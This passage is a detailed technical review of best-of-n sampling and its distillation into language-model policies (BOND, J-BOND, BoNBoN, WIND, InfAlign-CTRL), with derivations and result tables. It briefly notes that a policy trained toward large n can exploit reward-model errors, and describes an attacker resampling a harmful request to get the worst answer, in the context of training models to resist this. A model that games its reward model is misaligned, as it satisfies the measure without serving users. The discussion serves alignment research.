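Azar and colleagues arrived at a closely related objective without starting from best-of-n. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), grew out of a concern that direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, can regularise too weakly and end up with a policy that always gives the same answer. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, recounts that they first wrote down a general regularised objective containing a non-decreasing function Ψ, and then chose the identity for Ψ. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) presents it, the IPO objective is the average probability that a response from the policy is preferred to one from a fixed opponent, minus a KL penalty. When the opponent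 is the reference policy, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the corresponding reward as

r_IPO(x, y) = E_{z∼π_ref}[P(y preferred to z | x)].

The IPO reward equals the calibrated reward if the preference probability is 1 when y scores higher than the other response, ½ when they tie and 0 when y scores lower. If the preference probability is instead the probability that a person prefers y, the IPO reward also depends on the margin of each win. The narrow winner in the earlier example, with a calibrated reward of 0.75, would then have an IPO reward of only 0.52.

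Other choices of Ψ give other rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y is preferred to z are r(x, y) − r(x, z). Averaging over z leaves r(x, y) minus a constant for the prompt, so using the log-odds function for Ψ gives ordinary training on raw scores. The best-of-n reward takes the logarithm after averaging over opponents, whereas Ψ applies to each comparison before averaging, so the best-of-n reward does not come from this family in the same way.

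### Repeated responses and ties

Real language models have a finite set of responses of any given length, and the same response can turn up twice among the n draws. Suppose each response still has its own score. Let p_≤(y) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and p_<(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y with probability p_≤(y)ⁿ and strictly lower with probability p_<(y)ⁿ, so the exact best-of-n probability is

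π_n(y|x) = p_≤(y)ⁿ − p_<(y)ⁿ.

Sessa and colleagues factor this expression to show how it differs from the continuous formula:

π_n(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · p_≤(y)^(n−1) · Σ_{i=1}^{n} (p_<(y)/p_≤(y))^(i−1).

The sum corrects for repeated draws. It equals 1 for the worst response, which can win only if all n draws produce it. It approaches n for a rare response that outscores many others, because p_< and p_≤ are then almost equal. In the continuous case it is n for every response, which restores the earlier formula.

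With four equally likely responses and n = 4, the correction is substantial:

| Response | p_≤ | Correction factor | Probability under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| Second | 0.50 | 1.88 | 5.9% |
| Third | 0.75 | 2.41 | 25.4% |
| Highest | 1.00 | 2.73 | 68.4% |

The win rate is 77.9% instead of 80%, and the KL divergence is 0.590 nats instead of 0.636. The best possible win rate at 0.590 nats is 78.2%, so best-of-4 is still nearly optimal. Best-of-n matches KL-regularised training exactly only if the reward includes an extra term, the logarithm of the correction factor, divided by n − 1. This term lies between 0 and log n/(n − 1). Sessa and colleagues drop it in practice because they saw no significant effect from it.

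Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many earlier papers treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound. Suppose each response has an interval within [0, 1] whose width is the response's probability, and the intervals are arranged in order of score. Drawing a response is then like drawing a uniform random number and noting which interval it falls in, and best-of-n takes the largest of n such numbers. The formula gives the exact KL divergence for the numbers themselves. Keeping only the interval discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence.

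The bound can be very loose. With two equally likely responses, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it almost always returns the better one as n grows. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the bound is 3.62 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing. The win rate also levels off, at 75%, because half of the comparisons become ties between identical responses.

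Ties between different responses have the same effect. If the reference policy passes a test 30% of the time and every pass gets the same score, best-of-4 passes 76% of the time. Its win rate is 73% and its KL divergence is 0.45 nats. The value n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound on the win rate. By the counting argument, a tie for first place between two of the n + 1 responses does not change the average win rate, because ties get half credit, but a tie between three or more lowers it.

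Beirami and colleagues also bound the errors. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, and the win rate falls short of n/(n + 1) by at most (n − 1)δ/2. For n = 4 and δ = 0.001, these errors are at most 0.024 nats and 0.15 percentage points. Most long answers have probabilities far below 0.001, so both formulas should be accurate for them at moderate n.

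The formula can greatly overestimate the KL divergence for short factual answers. If the reference policy gives the top-scoring answer 80% of the time, the true divergence tends to 0.22 nats as n grows, while the formula already gives 2.05 at n = 20. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at about this n for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", using Google's Gemma 9B model. They chose the prompts by hand and used the response's own log-probability or its brevity as the reward, so the test shows that the problem occurs with a real model but not how often.

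Published curves that plot win rate against the KL formula therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is, since the true KL divergence is equal or lower at every point. Beirami and colleagues propose a replacement estimate that uses the reference policy's probability for the winning response. It never exceeds the old formula, and it followed the true value closely in their examples. They conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true KL divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but they have no proof.

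## How is a policy trained to imitate best-of-n?

Best-of-n generates n full responses for every answer it returns, so best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute as the reference policy. Distillation aims for the same quality from a single response. A developer fine-tunes the policy until one sample from it has the same distribution as the highest-scoring of n reference samples. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, similarly describe fine-tuning as doing the computation of inference during training rather than for every input.

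Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed BOND (best-of-n distillation), which trains the policy π to reduce its KL divergence from the distribution of the best-of-n winner, π_n = n · π_ref · u^(n−1).

### Forward and backward divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so a developer can minimise either of two quantities. The forward divergence, KL(π_n ‖ π), averages log(π_n/π) over the winners of best-of-n. Only the −log π(y|x) term depends on the policy, so reducing the divergence means making the winners more probable. The developer draws n reference responses, keeps the best, and fine-tunes on it as though a person had written it. This method doesn't need quantiles, but each training example requires generating n responses.

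The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_n), averages log(π/π_n) over the policy's own responses. Since π_n is the optimal policy for the reward log u with a KL coefficient of 1/(n − 1), minimising this divergence is the same as training on that reward. Ordinary policy-gradient training can do this. The developer samples a response from the policy, estimates its quantile, and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by

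log u(x, y) − log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))/(n − 1) − b,

where the baseline b is the average of the first two terms over the other responses in the batch. A response that does better than this average becomes more likely.

Both divergences are zero only when π = π_n, but they penalise different mistakes. The forward divergence is large when the policy rarely gives responses that best-of-n would return, so minimising it tends to spread the policy out. The backward divergence is large when the policy gives responses that best-of-n would almost never return, so minimising it can leave the policy with a few safe answers. For an untrained policy and n = 8, the forward divergence is 1.20 nats and the backward divergence is 4.92 nats, about three quarters of which comes from the worst quarter of the reference policy's responses.

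BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) · KL(π_n ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_n).

Setting w to 0 leaves only supervised fine-tuning on winners, and setting it to 1 leaves only the policy gradient. Sessa and colleagues mostly use ½.

### Is the reward the quantile or its logarithm?

In theory the reward should be the logarithm of the quantile, but Sessa and colleagues are inconsistent about what they used. They give the reward as the estimated quantile itself when they describe the policy gradient in practice, but as the logarithm of that estimate later in the paper. The plain quantile may be a slip.

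Using u instead of log u as the reward changes the target, but not drastically. With n = 8 and a KL coefficient of 1/7 in both cases, the backward term alone would lead to a win rate of 85.8% at a KL divergence of 0.95 nats with u, and 88.9% at 1.20 nats with log u. If a response scores below all the reference samples, its estimated quantile is zero and log u is minus infinity, so an implementation that uses log u needs a lower limit.

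### The summarisation experiment

Sessa and colleagues first tested BOND on XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. The policy was a fine-tuned T5 model (a fairly small language model from Google), and the reward came from another T5 model that scores whether a summary follows from its article. They set n to 8 and estimated quantiles from 16 reference samples per prompt. Every 500 training steps, they measured both divergences from best-of-8 using 32 samples.

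Weighting the two divergences equally kept both low, while training on only one did not. Equal weighting also raised the average log-quantile about as much as training on the backward divergence alone, and more than training on the forward divergence alone. The pattern was the same for n = 4 and n = 16. In a further run, replacing the 16 samples with a language model trained to predict quantiles gave very similar curves. Sessa and colleagues present these results only in plots. The measurements show how closely the policy copied best-of-n, but not whether people would prefer its summaries.

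### Replacing the reference with a moving anchor

Best-of-n is hard to distil directly when n is large. The forward term needs n samples per example, and π_n depends on the quantile u raised to the power n − 1, so a small error in u becomes a large error in the target. The developer also has to choose n in advance, and too large a value can lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

BOND's iterative version applies best-of-n repeatedly with a small n instead of once with a large n. If a policy already imitates best-of-n perfectly, taking the best of n of its samples is equivalent to dividing n² reference samples into n equal groups, picking the best sample in each group, and then picking the best of those. This gives the best of all n² samples. Applying best-of-n M times therefore gives best-of-n^M, so ten rounds of best-of-2 would give best-of-1,024.

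In each round, the policy learns to imitate best-of-n sampling from an anchor policy. The anchor starts as the reference policy, and the developer periodically replaces it with the latest trained policy. This keeps the quantiles informative. Responses at the 0.99 and 0.9 quantiles of the reference policy are both near the top of the scale, but against an anchor equivalent to best-of-64, their quantiles are 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53 and 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.001. The moving anchor lets BOND compare samples with others of a similar standard, an advantage it shares with evolution strategies.

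On XSum, Sessa and colleagues compared direct distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 with iterative distillation at n = 2 and n = 4, in which they updated the anchor every 1,000 steps. The direct runs levelled off, starting with the smallest n, while the iterative runs kept improving. In theory, direct runs should level off because the average log-quantile of a best-of-n winner is −1/n, so a perfect imitator of best-of-4 would stop at −0.25. Both approaches reached about the same log-quantile at any given KL divergence from the reference policy. Iteration therefore reaches a large effective n with less compute, but doesn't improve the trade-off between log-quantile and KL divergence.

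The drawback is that n no longer determines where training ends. If the imitation were exact and nothing else constrained the policy, it would eventually return only the top-scoring responses, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

### J-BOND

Drawing 16 reference samples for every prompt is expensive, so Sessa and colleagues ran their larger experiments with a cheaper algorithm, J-BOND. It repeatedly distils best-of-2 from a moving anchor. For each prompt, a training step works as follows:

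1. Draw one response from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Fine-tune on the better of the two anchor responses (the forward part).
3. Give the policy's response a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. Subtract the log-ratio of policy to anchor probability, and use the result in a policy gradient (the backward part).
4. Optionally add a further penalty, with weight γ, on the policy's KL divergence from the anchor.
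5. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction η of the way towards the policy's weights.

With only two anchor samples, an estimated quantile can be only 0, ½ or 1. Sessa and colleagues considered its logarithm too noisy to be useful, so they used a reward that is neither the quantile nor its logarithm. A response at quantile u scores below both anchor samples with probability (1 − u)², so its average reward is −2.77 · (1 − u)². They chose −2.77 so that this average equals log u at the median, where both are −0.69.

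The average reward matches log u well in the middle of the range but poorly at the ends. At the 10th percentile, the average reward is −2.25 and log u is −2.30. At the 1st percentile, the reward is −2.72 and log u is −4.61, so J-BOND penalises the worst responses less than log u would. Between the 0.9 and 0.99 quantiles, the reward rises by only 0.03, while log u rises by 0.10. Much of the incentive to produce excellent responses must therefore come from the forward part. Sessa and colleagues saw no gain from also penalising responses that lost to just one anchor sample.

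J-BOND was tested on Google's 2- and 7-billion-parameter Gemma models, using conversational prompts, a large reward model and equal weights on the two divergences. On the 7B model, moving the anchor by 2% at each step gave the same rewards as replacing it every 50 steps, but with clearly lower KL divergence from the reference policy. On the 2B model, a faster anchor raised rewards sooner, while a larger γ slowed the policy's drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

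The main baseline was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, trained on raw scores with KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than all four REINFORCE runs. Its KL divergence grew roughly linearly during training. A policy that doubled its effective n at a constant rate would behave similarly, since each doubling of a large n adds about 0.69 nats.

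These results are also plots. The rewards appear to come from the reward model used in training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain an independent judge would confirm. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1, and Sessa and colleagues report that the 7B version outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct in safety and instruction following. This result shows that J-BOND works in production, but not how much it contributed, because the two models differ in many other ways.

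### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

BOND generates new responses throughout training. Gui and colleagues instead draw n reference responses per prompt once, keep the best and the worst, and train on this fixed dataset. They call the method BoNBoN. Its loss has two parts:

α · (−log π(y_best|x)) + (1 − α) · (h − t_n)².

Here h measures how much training has widened the gap between the two responses:

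h = log(π(y_best|x)/π(y_worst|x)) − log(π_ref(y_best|x)/π_ref(y_worst|x)).

The target t_n is the average of h under the true best-of-n policy. For that policy, h equals (n − 1)(log u_best − log u_worst). The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n samples and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so

t_n = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

The target is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.1 for n = 8. The target at n = 8 corresponds to multiplying the odds of the best response over the worst by about 76 million. The squared term is the loss from identity preference optimisation (IPO) with its one free setting calculated in advance, so the developer doesn't have to search for it.

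Neither part worked well alone. Fine-tuning on winners only slightly improved on the reference policy. The squared term controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst responses, so a policy can satisfy it by making both less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The supervised part prevents this by keeping the best response probable. They set α to 0.005, which made the two parts contribute about equally.

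The best-of-n policy is only approximately the optimum of the squared term, although Gui and colleagues say it is the optimum of both parts. The squared term pulls every pair towards the same gap, while the gap under best-of-n varies from pair to pair. For n = 2 and an unrestricted policy, setting the derivative to zero gives a policy proportional to π_ref · e^(2u), whereas best-of-2 is proportional to π_ref · u. Their win rates are close, at 65.7% and 66.7% respectively.

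The BoNBoN experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than direct preference optimisation (DPO) or IPO, even when those methods used the same best-and-worst pairs. DPO and IPO could match its win rates only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. In one set of examples from the dialogue task, all the models compared had win rates of around 85%, a few points below the 88.9% that exact best-of-8 would achieve. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training responses and judged the results, so the experiment tests imitation well but does not show how the policies would fare with another judge.

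### Variational best-of-n: the backward divergence alone

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) minimises only the backward divergence. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with either the exact best-of-n probability or the simpler log-quantile reward. The two versions performed very similarly.

Before training, K reference samples are drawn for each prompt and their scores are stored. Looking up quantiles then takes little compute, and training takes as long as ordinary PPO. With n = 10, drawing K = 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on one graphics processor and gave results competitive with larger values of K. The number n appears only as a setting in the loss, so raising it from 8 to 512 requires no extra samples, whereas BoNBoN needs more responses for every prompt as n grows.

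Their first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a small GPT-2 model and a sentiment classifier as the reward. They trained about 30 models with each method, varying n or β. They then found the Pareto front, which is the set of models that no other trained model beat on both KL divergence and performance. The table gives the share of the front that came from each method.

| Method | Performance measured by win rate | Performance measured by average reward |
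|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on raw scores | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

BoNBoN does much worse here than in the experiments by Gui and colleagues. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the tasks, models and baselines differ, and shares of a front don't measure how far behind the other models were. But they suggest that BoNBoN's advantage may not carry over to every setting. Amini and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on winners alone moved the policy too far from the reference for the reward it gained.

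Their second task was summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B, with a larger reward model as a separate judge. They estimated quantiles from 200 samples and fitted a smooth curve to the logarithms, which also avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, which favour more probable words, and roughly tied with it at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the two lower temperatures.

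One weakness of the comparison with PPO is the choice of β. Amini and colleagues describe n = 100 for their method and β = 0.05 for PPO as equivalent settings, but β = 1/(n − 1) would be about 0.01. Raw scores are also on a different scale from log-quantiles, so there is no general conversion between n and PPO's β. A different β might have narrowed or widened PPO's gap.

### WIND: distillation as a game

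*Faster WIND* asks where iterative distillation ends up if each round also mixes some of the original reference policy back in. With suitable mixing weights, the process converges to a policy π* that is its own best opponent. No other policy gets a higher value of

E_{y∼π}[log P(a response from π* scores no higher than y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to beat the other. The logarithm makes the game awkward to solve from samples. A single comparison, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, gives an unbiased estimate of the win probability, but the logarithm of that score is either 0 or minus infinity. The WIND (win rate dominance) algorithm drops the logarithm and solves for the equilibrium using the plain win rate.

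When β = 0, any solution of the first game that iterative best-of-n reaches also solves the second. For small positive β, the paper proves that the difference between the solutions shrinks exponentially as β falls. However, the bound is informative only when β is well below the reference policy's probability of giving a top-scoring response. That probability is tiny for long answers, so the bound is of little use at any practical β. The bound may be pessimistic, because in a simulation with 100 possible responses per prompt, the two solutions were very close even at values of β where it guaranteed nothing.

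In each round, WIND draws two responses, y and y′, from the current policy π_t and records a win, tie or loss as P(y, y′) = 1, ½ or 0. It then fits the new log-probability of y, by least squares, to

[log π_t(y|x) + βη · log π_ref(y|x) + η · P(y, y′)]/(1 + βη),

plus a constant for the prompt, where η is a learning rate. A least-squares fit converges on the average of its targets, so over many examples the noisy win record averages out to the win rate. Two responses per prompt are therefore enough. SPPO, an earlier self-play method with a similar loss, draws several responses per prompt and compares them all.

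The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a separate preference model to decide the wins, and 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. These were the results after the third round:

| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (knowledge) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 77.2 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 8.20 |
| SPPO | 74.9 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1 | 77.4 | 65.8 | 7.78 |

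WIND took less time, mainly because it generated less data. The quality differences are small, the MMLU scores are practically equal, and the table reports no repeated runs. SPPO scored 8.03 on MT-Bench after its first round and then declined, so comparing only final rounds slightly favors WIND. The J-BOND baseline was a modified version, so the result is weaker evidence about the original algorithm.

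The methods differ a good deal in what they sample and when:

| Method | Loss | Responses per prompt | Comparison policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-BOND | Supervised loss plus policy gradient | One from the policy and two from the anchor at every step | Moving anchor |
| BoNBoN | Supervised loss plus squared loss on the best–worst gap | n from the reference policy, once | Fixed reference |
| Variational best-of-n | Policy gradient | K from the reference policy once, then one from the policy at every step | Fixed reference |
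| WIND | Squared loss on log-probabilities | Two from the current policy in each round | Current policy |

### Where imitation falls short of best-of-n

In both tasks that Amini and colleagues tested, true best-of-n outperformed every trained model. On the summaries, it had the highest win rate and average reward at all four temperatures, as measured by a judge that was not used to select the responses. Gui and colleagues likewise found that BoNBoN did not fully match best-of-n, though it came closer than their other trained models.

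Part of the gap comes from imperfect training and noisy quantiles, but some of it may be harder to remove. Best-of-n chooses a response after the reward model has scored n finished ones, while a distilled policy has to write a good response one token at a time, without seeing any scores. The policy also has to generalize to new prompts, whereas best-of-n applies the reward model to each one.

Balashankar and colleagues' calibrated training did at least as well as the two imitation methods they compared it with, so imitating best-of-n may not be the best use of training resources either.

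*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that a trained policy needs retraining when people's preferences change, while best-of-n needs only a new reward model. Whether distillation takes less compute overall depends on how much the policy is used before it is retrained. In the film-review task, storing 32 samples for each of 5,000 prompts takes 160,000 responses. Best-of-10 generates nine extra responses per query, so it would reach that number after about 18,000 queries. Training also takes compute, which raises the break-even point, but a widely used model would still pass it quickly.

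## How can a calibrated reward be reshaped for the way a model is sampled?

Distillation trains a policy so that a single response is about as good as the best of n. Many developers instead generate n responses and use the best one, and a policy trained to do well with one response is not optimal for this. A similar mismatch arises when an attacker sends a model the same harmful request n times and uses the worst answer. In both cases, the developer can apply a function Φ to the calibrated reward before training, chosen to suit how the final response will be picked.

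### Why the sampling procedure matters

Suppose policy A always gives a response with a calibrated reward of 0.75, while policy B gives a response scoring 0.98 half the time and one scoring 0.2 the other half. The table shows how often each policy beats the reference policy when both sides draw one response, keep the best of four, or keep the worst of four.

| Policy | One response | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
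|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.75 | 75% | 32% | 99.6% |
| B: 0.98 or 0.2 | 59% | 86% | 62% |

The best of four reference responses scores above 0.75 in 68% of cases (1 − 0.75⁴), so extra draws help the reference policy but not policy A. In four draws, policy B has a 94% chance of producing at least one response at 0.98, but the same chance of producing at least one at 0.2.

Balashankar and colleagues call the figures in the last two columns inference-time win rates. Each is how often the trained policy's selected response beats the reference policy's when both policies use the same selection procedure. Their framework, InfAlign, maximises this win rate minus β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy.

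Balashankar and colleagues apply the KL penalty to the policy, not to the distribution of selected responses, because a model trained to resist repeated attacks must still be useful for tasks where nobody is picking its worst answer. If the penalty instead compared the selected responses of the policy with those of the reference model, a change of variables would turn the problem back into ordinary alignment.

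### The reward behind the best policy

For any selection procedure, reference policy, reward model and β, there is a transformed reward R that makes ordinary KL-regularised training lead to the best policy for that procedure. The proof works backwards from the answer. If π* is the best policy, set

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

With this reward, the optimum of ordinary training, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β), is π* itself. So in principle, a developer loses nothing by changing only the reward and keeping the usual training algorithm. But the formula for R can't be used to find π*, because it takes π* as an input.

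A second result describes R without assuming that π* is known. If W is the inference-time win rate and its derivatives exist, the reward and the policy must satisfy two equations together:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

R(x, y) = ∂W/∂π(y|x), evaluated at π = π*.

The second equation sets the reward of a response to the rate at which W would rise if the policy gave that response slightly more often. With a single draw, W is the average calibrated reward, so this rate is u and the identity transformation is optimal. With best-of-n, the value of a response also depends on what else the policy produces. In best-of-4, for example, a response with a calibrated reward of 0.75 adds little if the other three draws usually include a better one.

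Balashankar and colleagues consider it impractical, for a language model, to solve the equations by alternately computing R for the current policy and the best policy for that R, because each evaluation of R requires a sum over every possible response and it is unclear whether the alternation would end at the optimum.

### Calibrate, transform, train

Their practical method, InfAlign-CTRL (for "calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning"), has three steps:

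1. Draw K reference responses for each training prompt and score them. Estimate the calibrated reward u of each new response from these scores.
2. Replace u with Φ(u), where Φ depends on the selection procedure.
3. Train the policy with Φ(u) as the reward, using any standard algorithm for KL-regularised training.

The method is simple because, for sampling procedures that depend only on ranks, Φ doesn't have to change with the model. These procedures multiply the probability of each response by some function g of its quantile among the policy's own responses. For best-of-n, g(q) = q^(n−1), and for worst-of-n, g(q) = (1 − q)^(n−1).

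If scores are continuous, the calibrated rewards u of reference responses are uniform on [0, 1]. Training on Φ(u) changes their density from 1 to one proportional to e^(Φ(u)/β). Let F(u) be the share of the trained policy's responses with a calibrated reward of at most u. The selection procedure then multiplies the density at u by g(F(u)), up to a constant. None of these steps depends on the reward model or the reference policy, so the inference-time win rate and the KL divergence are the same for any choice of either.

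The developer can therefore choose Φ on a toy problem in which the responses are numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and the reward is the number itself. The win rates become

best-of-n: 1 − n ∫₀¹ F(u)ⁿ u^(n−1) du,

worst-of-n: n ∫₀¹ (1 − F(u))ⁿ (1 − u)^(n−1) du.

In the first formula, n·u^(n−1) is the density of the reference policy's best response, and F(u)ⁿ is the probability that all n of the trained policy's responses score below it. Evaluating a candidate Φ takes a few numerical integrals and no language-model training.

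### Choosing the transformation

The two coupled equations are also manageable on the toy problem. For best-of-n they become

Φ(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(n−1) v^(n−1) dv, where F has a density proportional to e^(Φ(u)/β).

Balashankar and colleagues look for a fixed point by updating Φ and F in turn until neither changes. For worst-of-n, 1 − F(v) replaces F(v) and 1 − v replaces v.

The best-of-n win rate is a concave function of the policy, so any solution of these equations is the optimum, although the iteration may still not converge. The worst-of-n win rate is convex, so a solution may be only a local optimum.

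An improvement matters most where Φ is steepest. For best-of-n, the slope is n² · F(u)^(n−1) · u^(n−1), which is large only if n − 1 other draws from the trained policy and n − 1 from the reference policy would probably all fall below u. With n = 4 and an untrained policy, the slope is 0.25 at the median and 8.5 at the 0.9 quantile, so a small improvement at the 0.9 quantile is worth 34 times as much as one at the median. For worst-of-n, Φ is steepest at the bottom.

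The fixed-point solution has to be recomputed for every β. Balashankar and colleagues therefore also try a simpler family,

Φ_t(u) = sign(t) · e^(tu).

A positive t puts most of the reward differences near the top of the scale. A negative t puts most of them near the bottom, and the minus sign keeps the function increasing. When t is close to zero, the function is almost a straight line, so it acts like the identity with a rescaled β. In calculations, t = 5 came close to the fixed-point solution for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4. The matching values for worst-of-2 and worst-of-4 were −5 and −10.

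The formulas give the following win rates when β is set so that every policy has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, the same as best-of-4 sampling from the reference policy.

| Transformation Φ(u) | One response | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 80.4% | 82.6% | 92.1% |
| log u | 80.0% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| e^(10u) | 74.0% | 89.6% | 70.5% |
| −e^(−10u) | 77.3% | 72.3% | 97.0% |

Training for best-of-4 raises the best-of-4 win rate by 7 points over the identity, but lowers the single-response win rate by 6. It also performs much worse against an attacker, because the policy still produces bad responses that selection would discard. The logarithm gives an 80% win rate in both of the first two columns because it makes the policy equivalent to best-of-4. The best of four such responses is the best of 16 reference responses, which beats the best of four other reference responses with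 probability 16/20.

A worst-of-4 win rate of 97% means that the worst of the model's four answers is nearly always better than the reference policy's worst of four, but that answer could still be harmful. The calculation assumes that the attacker ranks answers using the training reward model.

β has no common meaning across these transformations. The values behind the table are about 0.2 for u, 6,400 for e^(10u), which reaches 22,026 at the top of its range, and 0.005 for −e^(−10u).

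### Tests on dialogue and summaries

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, as both the reward model and the policy. They fine-tuned the policy on preferred responses to obtain the reference policy, drew K = 100 reference responses per prompt, and trained with PPO. They targeted best-of-n sampling on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, and worst-of-n sampling on Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues. The larger PaLM-2 M served as a separate judge.

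The baselines were PPO on raw scores, IPO, BOND and BoNBoN, all of which aim at the quality of a single response. These were the largest improvements over the best baseline:

| Task | Procedure | Best transformation | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best of 4 | e^(10u) | Up to 3% |
| Summaries | Best of 4 | e^(10u) | Up to 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst of 4 | −e^(−10u) | Up to 5% |

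The gains are roughly the size the toy problem predicts, but the transformation may not account for all of the improvement. With single responses, the identity version had already beaten the baselines on the dialogue tasks but not on the summaries, so the 8% gain on the summaries is better evidence for reshaping the reward.

Comparing values of t gives more direct evidence. On the helpfulness data, e^(5u) did better than e^(10u) for best-of-2 and worse for best-of-4, as the toy problem predicted. Both beat the baselines at n = 2, 4 and 32, so a developer who guesses n wrongly may still benefit. On helpfulness and summaries, the advantage over the baselines was larger at n = 32 than at n = 4.

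Two details of the set-up are unclear. The experiments used β values from 0.01 to 0.09, which suit e^(10u) only if the researchers rescaled the transformed reward. The researchers attribute the harmlessness gain to calibration on each prompt's median reward, but their method as defined uses the full ranking.

Exponential transformations also beat the baselines on helpfulness under rewind-and-repeat, with the score threshold at the 85th percentile of reference scores and a limit of 32 attempts. This procedure falls slightly outside the theorem because its threshold is a quantile of the reference policy's responses rather than the trained policy's. The same reasoning still applies, since the threshold is a fixed value of u.

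The comparison with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is more limited. GRPO is a widely used algorithm that draws a group of responses to each prompt from the policy being trained and standardises their rewards within the group. Balashankar and colleagues ran only one round of its outer loop, so the policy that generated the groups stayed fixed. They used 100 responses per group and two training epochs so that both methods scored about the same number of responses. InfAlign-CTRL performed about as well as GRPO on single responses and better on best-of-4. However, this restricted version of GRPO lost the benefit of drawing groups from an improving policy, and its objective was not designed for best-of-4, so the result is weak evidence about GRPO as developers normally run it.

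Calibration took about 29% of total training time. This estimate is based on 100 forward passes per prompt for calibration and 80 epochs of training, each taking as long as three forward passes, which gives 100/340. The share depends heavily on the length of training and would be 63% with 20 epochs.

### Weighting responses by their rank in the current policy

*Compute Aligned Training* puts the selection procedure into the gradient instead of the reward. Let P_< be the probability that a response from the current policy scores strictly below y. By the exact best-of-n formula, the probability of selecting y is

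(P_< + π(y|x))ⁿ − P_<ⁿ.

If P_< stays fixed and y is rare, the derivative with respect to π(y|x) is close to n · P_<^(n−1). The method multiplies the policy gradient of each response by this weight.

P_< is a calibrated reward measured against the current policy, so the weight is the usual best-of-n factor n·u^(n−1) with u = P_<. For n = 4, the weight is 2.92 at the 0.9 quantile, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at the 0.1 quantile. Training therefore hardly pushes the worst responses down, which makes sense when selection will discard them anyway.

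The method estimates u from the batch of responses generated for the update, so it needs no stored reference samples. As in evolution strategies, the scale changes as the policy changes, whereas InfAlign's scale stays fixed.

The weight is an approximation, because making one response more likely also changes the chance that every other response wins. As a result, adding a constant to all rewards changes the weighted gradient, even though it doesn't change which policy is best for best-of-n. In the experiments on maths problems, the weights multiply rewards that GRPO has already standardised, so that zero corresponds to the group's average reward.

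The gradient also becomes noisier as n grows, because a few responses receive most of the weight. When u is uniform, the effective batch size is (2n − 1)/n² of the actual size, or 44% for n = 4 and 3% for n = 64. *Compute Aligned Training* lists severe variance inflation among its limitations.

The best-of-n version was tested only on proteins, using the protein language model ProtGPT2. In both tasks, the reward was a known function of hydrophobicity, a protein's tendency to repel water. In the first task, the reward had a low peak that was easy to reach and a higher one beyond a penalised region. In the second, the model had to generate a protein whose hydrophobicity offset that of an input protein. The table gives the average reward of the best response.

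| Task | Training | 1 response | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | Standard | 3.18 | 5.30 | 10.06 |
| Two peaks | For best-of-4 | 9.73 | 11.92 | 12.16 |
| Offsetting | Standard | 7.26 | 8.02 | 8.89 |
| Offsetting | For best-of-4 | 5.82 | 9.05 | 9.94 |

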